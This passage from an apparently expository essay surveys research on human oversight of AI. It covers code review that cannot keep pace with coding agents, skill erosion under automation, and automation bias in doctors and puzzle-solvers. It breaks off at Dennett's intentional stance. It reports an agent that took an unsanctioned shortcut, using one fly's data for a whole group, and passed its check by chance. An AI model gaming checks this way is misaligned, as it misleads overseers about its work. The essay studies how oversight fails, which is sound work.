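The reviewer lacks what Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, called situation awareness. A person with it perceives what is going on, understands what it means and foresees what will happen next. Here the reviewer would have to see the changed line, understand that the credit figure may be out of date, and foresee that a customer could spend the same credit twice. A programmer who had rewritten the checkout personally would already know most of this, but someone who delegated the work has to piece it together afterwards. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues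 that even changing a font size took a long time in agent-written code, because the developer first had to understand what the agent had done.

*Hedwig* (2026), a study of how much freedom to give coding agents, surveyed 21 other experienced users. Twelve were concerned about losing their own understanding of the code, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, which would interrupt them less often but give them more to catch up on each time.

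### More code than people can read

Careful reading also takes time. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analysed data from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own work. They found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate, at which reviewers found more than half of the defects in the code.

AI systems write much faster than that. Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, sets of changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. At a software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, which would take 20 minutes to review at 200 lines an hour. If a developer runs four agents and each finishes one such change every 15 minutes, together they produce 16 changes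 an hour, or 1,056 lines, which would take more than five hours to read. To keep up, the developer would have to review each change in under four minutes. Even a single agent working at this pace would write 264 lines an hour, which is more than a person could carefully review in that time.

The company that He and colleagues studied experienced a milder version of this over several months. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate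 is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

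People did more reviewing in total, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a reviewer's written comments therefore rose from about 39 to 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A fairly firm limit on how much careful review people will do would produce this pattern. However, a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong.

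This did no obvious harm to the company. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. When people did review AI-written changes, they wrote slightly more comments than on others of similar size, and the changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. This makes it less likely that reviewers were approving AI-written changes without checking them. But a team reverses a faulty change only when somebody notices the fault, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say their measures could have missed slower damage.

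People could also have read more of the code. At the April 2026 median of 61 lines each, a developer's 44 pull requests a month come to about 2,700 lines, which would take 13 to 14 hours to read carefully. The actual time is probably higher because some changes are very long. Even so, the decline in human review seems partly a choice about how to spend time, and the flat rate of reversals gives that choice some support.

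### What developers do instead of reading everything

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues avoided reading everything in several ways, such as judging the agent by its plan. One said they looked at the plan and the finished work and didn't care what the agent did in between. Another had stopped following each step because it was too slow, and instead spent the time writing detailed specifications before the agent wrote any code.

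A plan reduces the load on working memory as a chunk does, by replacing hundreds of lines with a few ideas. But a chess master knows from long practice what a familiar group of pieces can do, while someone reading a plan has to assume that the agent followed it and that it includes everything important. In the store credit example, the agent followed its plan to save the results of slow lookups and reuse them, but nothing in the plan showed that customers could spend their credit twice.

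Tests have a similar weakness. A test for whether the same credit can be spent twice exists only if somebody thought of that danger beforehand. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box and never read it. This would save a lot of work and may be the right approach for some programs, but people would have to imagine failures in advance instead of spotting them in the code, which also takes expertise.

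Some developers skim, for example by looking only at the names of new functions and asking the agent about any that seem out of place. This should work best when they know the code well enough to notice something odd. But developers also relied on the agent where they knew least. One trusted it on how to use a software library they had never worked with. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". A beginner can read every line and still miss a mistake because they lack the chunks that would make it stand out.

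One developer gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when their answers matched. If each agent is wrong one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. But models trained on similar material may well make the same mistakes, and then matching answers are much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

The interviews, from the summer of 2025, show which shortcuts experienced people consider good enough, but not how many errors the shortcuts let through.

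### Checking afterwards, during and beforehand

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents could analyse videos of fruit flies by methods that a biologist would accept. The fieldwork is useful mainly because it shows in detail how particular errors of this kind arose. Samir Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the three sources are not independent.

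In one task, the agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's method. Anyone who had checked only the answer would have trusted a method that could fail badly on another set of flies.

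Reviewing an agent's work can take far longer than checking its answer. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Adults read English non-fiction at roughly 240 words a minute, so reading the log once would take about half an hour. A user could check the answer faster with a list of birthplaces and a map. Another AI system could summarize the log, but the user would then have to trust the summary.

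An overseer who watches an agent work can stop a mistake before it spreads, but has less time to think. In one task, the agent had to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward, and the laboratory's lead researcher used a simple graph to check its work. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on the graph should rise and fall in turn. The graph turns a long table of coordinates into one familiar pattern, so someone who knows how flies walk can see at a glance whether the analysis has gone badly wrong.

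The same graph can fail to show a small error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the lines still alternate, but the labels no longer match the movements. The scientists also examined the results after the tests had run rather than watching the agents live, so the case is better evidence of what a good warning signal might look like than of people's ability to monitor an agent in real time.

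The third option is to steer the agent beforehand through its instructions and permissions. The team disagreed about how much to tell it. Short instructions let the agent choose its own method, which made its wrong assumptions easier to see. Long instructions gave it intermediate steps and helpful code, but the project's supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, but the long ones cost more to run.

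Steering reduces what a person has to catch later, but they have to think of the important constraints before seeing any work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they found this hard. They over-explained simple things, such as which programming language to use, and did not always know in advance which details the agent would get wrong. Someone who has analysed fly videos by hand knows to insist on an average for each fly, but a person who has always left the analysis to an agent may not think of it.

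### When delegation takes away practice

People learn chunks through practice. Simon and Chase estimated that a chess master recognises tens of thousands of patterns and that reaching the highest level takes about ten years. If overseers rely on such patterns to spot mistakes, and AI agents now do the work that people used to learn them from, delegation could gradually weaken oversight.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. That person rarely controls the process by hand, so their skill declines. Yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has gone wrong. They also need to know what state the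 plant is in. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge also warned that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by doing it manually, and that later generations would lack that experience. Automation might therefore erode experts' skills and prevent beginners from acquiring them. The evidence on these two dangers is quite different.

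The best-known recent study of experts is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on certain dates. In the three months before the system was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

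Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and some other differences, but had no record of how long each doctor looked. The detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, which was also lower than the starting rate, although trials usually find that such systems raise it. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

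If AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably not lost their skill in Bainbridge's sense. They had been practising for almost 28 years on average, and three months is unlikely to have erased patterns they had learned over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who grow used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a problem of attention, and it might disappear soon after the doctors stopped using AI.

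A Norwegian trial fits this interpretation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
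|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and once it was removed, their rate was almost the same as before they had used it, after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial used a different measure from the Polish study and tested doctors after the AI had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase. The Sánchez review calls the Polish result an early signal. It does not cover the Norwegian trial, which weakens the Polish result as evidence of lasting harm. Neither study tested what happens after years of AI use.

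### Learning to program with AI

Stronger evidence suggests that AI can hinder beginners' learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin report an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers worked on tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

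The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill that an overseer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them something. Among programmers with AI, those who left the coding to it generally did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas did much better. But they chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may have been the ones who preferred to ask questions.

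Other experiments suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on how people use it. In two laboratory experiments on learning to code, reported in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2025), Matthias Lehmann, Philipp Cornelius and Fabian Sting found no overall effect on learning. However, students who had AI write solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well, while students who asked for explanations understood more. In a much larger mathematics experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48%. When the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

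These experiments lasted an hour or a few lessons, while professional skill takes years to develop. People who do badly on a quiz right after a task might learn the material later, when they need it. But the results match what we would expect from chunking, since someone who receives a finished solution gets less practice in the steps that lead to it.

### Whether overseers still need the old skills

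One objection is that people have always given up skills when machines took over the work, and learned others instead. Few programmers today can write the basic instructions that a processor carries out, because programs called compilers produce them, and software is no worse for it. Developers who use agents may need less skill at writing code and more at describing what they want, designing systems and writing tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect this kind of shift, from writing code towards design and review.

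People can also become experts in overseeing agents. One developer in the interviews was getting a sense of what the agent nearly always got right and what it tended to get wrong. Such knowledge could work like a chess player's patterns and help reviewers decide where to look. At the company He and colleagues studied, the benefit of AI kept growing for months after a developer started using it. This may reflect learning, although the AI models improved over the same period and busy developers also tended to use them more.

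The comparison with compilers is imperfect because an agent chooses its own method, and somebody has to judge whether the choice was sound. A compiler follows fixed rules so reliably that programmers almost never check its output. The agent that used one fly to represent the whole group produced an acceptable number. People could see what was wrong only because they knew how the analysis should be done, so checking the agent's work still required the skill they had once used to do the analysis themselves.

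An overseer therefore needs less skill at doing the work by hand if they can check the result in some other way. Losing that skill may do little harm if tests cover everything that matters or a computer can verify a proof. It does more harm where the method matters or where nobody can list the possible failures in advance.

Overseeing agents is also a skill that needs its own practice, including seeing failures and finding out what caused them. A reliable agent rarely fails, so its overseer gets little of this practice, and a new model may fail in different ways from the one the overseer has learned to watch. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems in industrial plants, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. The same applies to overseeing AI agents.

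## Intuitive judgement and deference to AI answers

A radiologist who reads a scan before looking at the software's suggestion can compare that suggestion with their own opinion. Many AI tools show their answer straight away, so the person judges that answer instead of working one out. Seeing the answer first affects what even a skilled and attentive overseer notices.

### When the AI answers first

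A number that people see before making an estimate tends to pull the estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question. One explanation is that people start from the number and stop adjusting once they reach a figure that seems plausible. Another is that the number brings to mind facts that fit it. An AI's answer probably influences people more than the wheel did, and to some extent it ought to, because it usually carries real information.

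People also take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or almost blended into it. Participants judged the easily read statements true slightly more often. In conversation, smooth speech is a fairly good sign of truth, because someone who doesn't know the answer tends to hesitate and rephrase. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* that AI output usually lacks these signs of uncertainty. A language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, and training on human approval can make its wrong answers more persuasive.

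People usually stop to deliberate when something feels wrong, for example when two answers conflict. Suppose someone asks an AI the bat-and-ball problem before thinking about it, and the AI wrongly answers ten cents. The person has no answer of their own to conflict with it. If they had already thought of ten cents, the AI would seem to confirm it. Only someone who had already worked out the correct answer, five cents, would notice a conflict. This is why some procedures, known as cognitive forcing, make people answer before they see the AI's answer.

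### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots and other users of automated aids in the 1990s, distinguished two errors that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by deleting a file that an AI reviewer wrongly marked as unused. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a security hole, because the machine didn't flag it.

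Errors of omission are harder to guard against, since there is no advice on the screen to question. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiologists' news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that tracked the eye movements of people reading mammograms. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that the median reader caught fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The missing flag therefore probably affected both where they searched and how they judged what they saw.

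### Three experiments with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a 2026 preprint by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, reports the largest recent test of errors of commission, with three preregistered experiments and 1,372 people. In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven problems similar to the bat-and-ball problem. About a third worked alone, and the rest could ask a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, GPT-4o, give the correct answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

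People working alone solved 46% of the problems. People who could consult a chatbot solved 71% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

The chatbot caused fewer errors than the 80% figure suggests. Its wrong answers were ones that tend to come to mind anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. If the chatbot made no difference on problems where people didn't consult it, the whole drop in accuracy came from the 53% of problems where they did. This means people lost about 27 right answers for every 100 times they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In the other 53 or so cases where they gave its wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without it.

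Shaw and Nave call the behaviour cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, they report surrender in 73% of the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. This figure includes every case in which the person gave the same wrong answer, even if they had thought hard and made the usual mistake. The experiments measured people's answers and confidence, but not how much they thought.

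More worryingly, people with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident.

The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, which had 450, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. In both experiments, everyone had access to the chatbot on all but one randomly placed problem, which served as the comparison.

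| Share of problems solved | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot, about half of whose answers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 33% | 39% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64% | 63% |

In four of the five conditions, people did slightly better on average with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than without it, because they gained more from its right answers than they lost from its wrong ones. The advantage disappeared only when pay and feedback got people to solve nearly two thirds of the problems by themselves. In the last two experiments, each person's score without the chatbot comes from only one problem.

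Pay and feedback made people more discerning. They rejected 42% of wrong answers, up from 20%, and followed right answers slightly more often. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% without the chatbot. Because the same people received both pay and feedback, it is unclear which of the two helped.

People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong answers. People who enjoyed effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a short intelligence test, did better when the chatbot was wrong. These are correlations, and in the second experiment the intelligence test scores did not predict who followed the chatbot.

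### Doctors with wrong advice

An earlier, much-cited study of radiologists gives mixed evidence on whether professionals do better in their own field than most people do on unfamiliar puzzles. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

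| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The inexperienced radiologists did almost exactly as well as if they had accepted four in five suggestions at random. Their overall accuracy on the 40 mammograms comes to about 62%, lower than the 70% accuracy of the suggestions alone. The very experienced radiologists reached about 71%. They also departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so the same people both over-relied and under-relied on the AI.

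The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, and no group read the same mammograms unaided. We therefore can't tell how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused, and some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been harder to rate.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

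The physicians given recommendations with planted errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those given unaltered ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, against 90.5%. If they did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they must have got about 62% right on the altered ones, so they resisted or never read many of the errors. The trial shows clearly that even trained doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group without AI and none without training, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have done better on their own or whether the course helped.

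Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice over time that an AI was wrong. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 invented patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the result of each decision immediately. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "high" and 56% of those labelled "low". Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, when the correct rating for both was 50.

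The physicians had less evidence than it seems, so their deference was not necessarily blindness to evidence. On average, they treated about 27 patients with the "high" label and 17 with the "low" one. In groups that small, recovery rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six, even if the patients are identical. A physician with good reason to trust the labels could therefore have reasonably continued to trust them. Vinas and colleagues accept that the deference may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had probably assumed that someone had validated the system.

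In their second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so its effectiveness was zero, but the 118 physicians rated it at 68 in one group and 47 in the other. This error is harder to excuse because they had each treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated on average, enough for the effect of such a powerful drug to be visible. However, people often come to believe in useless remedies when most patients get better anyway. Without a group that saw no labels, we can't tell how much of the mistaken belief came from the AI, though the AI probably accounts for the gap between the two ratings.

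Perceived reliability and attitudes towards AI made no clear difference to how physicians used the drug in the first experiment, whereas trust did make a difference in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Asking overseers whether they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to predict who will follow it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. It also describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made their decisions worse than they were with no advice. Non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong advice more often.

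There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, and it is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations that looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A program trained to identify which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help did little better than guessing. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it reveals little about what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, because those cases may have been too few to change the notes as a whole.

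### Rejecting good advice

People can also give machines too little weight. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people chose to bet on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

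Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's had not. People may trust an AI too much if its mistakes are hidden and too little if they are obvious, even when its accuracy is the same.

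Doctors have also failed to use good advice from language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Sánchez reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone, so part of the gap may reflect how the physicians asked their questions. But physicians who gave GPT-4 the cases with the researchers' prompts and copied its answers would have scored far higher. The radiologists Moehring and colleagues studied also gave their AI tool too little weight.

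Pearson and colleagues tested whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's. They showed 295 people 80 photographs of faces, half of them synthetic, and asked which were real. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half of the predictions were wrong. The source made no significant difference to how often participants agreed with the advice or how often they were right.

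Participants agreed with 76% of the correct predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues take this as a sign that participants used the advice strategically, but much of the difference would have appeared even if nobody had read the advice. In an earlier study, people without advice were right about 67% of the time, so they would have agreed with about 67% of correct predictions and 33% of wrong ones without seeing them. The advice seems to have moved about one judgement in ten towards the prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong. It had far less influence than in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, perhaps because people can form an impression of a face almost immediately.

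### When people improve on an AI

These opposite errors help explain why people working with AI so often do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that the result depended heavily on which of them was better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems analysed.

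Two tasks from a single study in their sample show how this can happen. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that being good at a task also makes people good at deciding when to trust an AI's answer. For example, people who are good at identifying birds can often see when the AI has got one wrong, while people who detect fake reviews only slightly better than a coin toss have no good basis for overruling it and are often wrong when they do. If this suggestion is right, the value of a human decision-maker will tend to fall as AI systems overtake people at more tasks, unless people have information that the system lacks.

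However, *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise advanced AI, notes that the shortfall in the 2024 analysis disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. The shortfall also appeared only in decision tasks. In tasks such as writing or making images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be chance. Comparing the combination with whichever of the two did better also sets the standard a little too high, because part of the better performer's lead may be luck.

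In their 2026 analysis, which covers generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That arrangement avoids having to decide whose answer to accept. The finding is only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### When deference is rational

If a person is less accurate than the AI and can't tell which of its answers are wrong, they do best by following it. So calling deference a bias requires showing that checking would have been worth the effort.

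Checking changes the share of right answers by (1 − *a*)*c* − *sa*, where, as before, *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that a person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that they wrongly change. If a right answer is worth *V* and a check costs *k*, both in minutes of work, checking is better than following the AI only if

(1 − *a*)*c* − *sa* > *k*/*V*.

A fairly good checker might correct 60% of errors and change 2% of right answers to wrong ones, in a job where each right answer saves an hour.

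| AI accuracy | Right answers gained per 100 checks | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 | 17 minutes |
| 70% | 17 | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 4 | 2½ minutes |
| 95% | 1 | 40 seconds |
| 97% | None | None |

Longer checks are worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If a wrong answer wastes a 40-hour week, this person should spend up to 26 minutes checking an AI that is right 95% of the time. But if the AI is right 97% of the time, they should not check at all, however high the stakes, because they would spoil slightly more answers than they fixed. The 97% result assumes that accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one. If wrongly rejecting an answer causes only a short delay, checking can still be worthwhile when the AI is nearly always right.

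Nearly all the experiments on deference fall near the top of this table. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's study, as were three of the six recommendations in the Pakistan study and 12 of the 40 suggestions in Dratsch's. Researchers use high error rates because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough errors. But participants didn't know the error rate, and those who had used ChatGPT before had reason to trust it, since it would normally solve far more than half of such puzzles. These studies measure how people respond to an error, not how much harm deference does in ordinary use, which also depends on how often errors occur.

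In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people solved 46% of the problems on their own. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. If people treated every chatbot the same way, a rough calculation suggests that having one would help them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69% of the problems, compared with 95% if they always asked it and copied the answer. With an AI that good, they would lose more correct answers by under-using it than by over-relying on it.

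Results from medical screening also support the sceptics. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in the ordinary way, by two radiologists, or with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. Radiologists may well have followed some of the system's mistakes, but its benefits outweighed those mistakes.

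Even so, the best policy is to follow the AI most of the time and know when not to, rather than always defer to it. An AI with an average accuracy of 95% might be right in 99% of 90 routine cases and 59% of 10 unusual ones. Someone who always follows it gets 95 right. If the checker in the table checks all 100 cases, they get about 96 right, because they replace some correct routine answers with wrong ones. If they check only the 10 unusual cases, they get about 97 right with a tenth of the work.

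There is stronger evidence that people struggle to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. The inexperienced radiologists accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. If people accept an AI's answers at the same rate however reliable it is, their accuracy will fall as fast as the AI's when it meets unfamiliar cases, and they may not notice. This is a particular problem for overseers, whose job is to catch the AI's errors. An overseer who accepts every answer adds nothing to the AI's accuracy, even if that accuracy is high.

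People can hardly adjust how much they trust AI answers if they never learn which ones were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the research had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in the studies that provided this feedback, though this finding is tentative. Feedback can arrive within seconds in a laboratory experiment, but a doctor may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong, and a developer who approves faulty code may have moved to another project by the time it fails.

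## Seeing AI systems as minds

An overseer who seldom learns which answers were wrong still has to predict what the system will do next, and most people do this as they would for another person. If a colleague picks up an umbrella, we suppose that they expect rain and want to stay dry. Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for this everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. A developer does the same when saying that a coding agent "thought" a file was unused or "wanted" the tests to pass.

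### The intentional stance

The best-known analysis of this practice is *True Believers* (1981), in which the American philosopher Daniel Dennett compared three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do. For example, anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, its design no longer shows what it will do, and the prediction has to rely on physics.

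Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to credit the agent with every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. For desires, the predictor starts with basic ones such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the agent would see as a means to them.

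A person playing against a chess computer can reason that it won't take a knight because it would then lose its rook, even if they know nothing about the program and couldn't follow its calculations. Most positions allow many legal moves, but Dennett estimated that only about half a dozen have any merit. By treating the computer as a rational player, the person can therefore rule out most of the others, even when they can't predict the exact move.

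The intentional stance works better than a mechanical account when the mechanics are too complicated to calculate and the goal matters more than the details. In Dennett's example, a woman on the telephone learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian who tracked every particle could predict the same thing, but would need far more information and would not see that a different route or shop would have led to the same result.

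We can take the intentional stance toward some things without getting any better at predicting them. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put. The stance also doesn't clearly settle what people believe when they contradict or deceive themselves.

All three stances apply to a language model, and they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a paper on an obscure subject, and the chatbot has no web access.

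| Stance | What it assumes | What it predicts |
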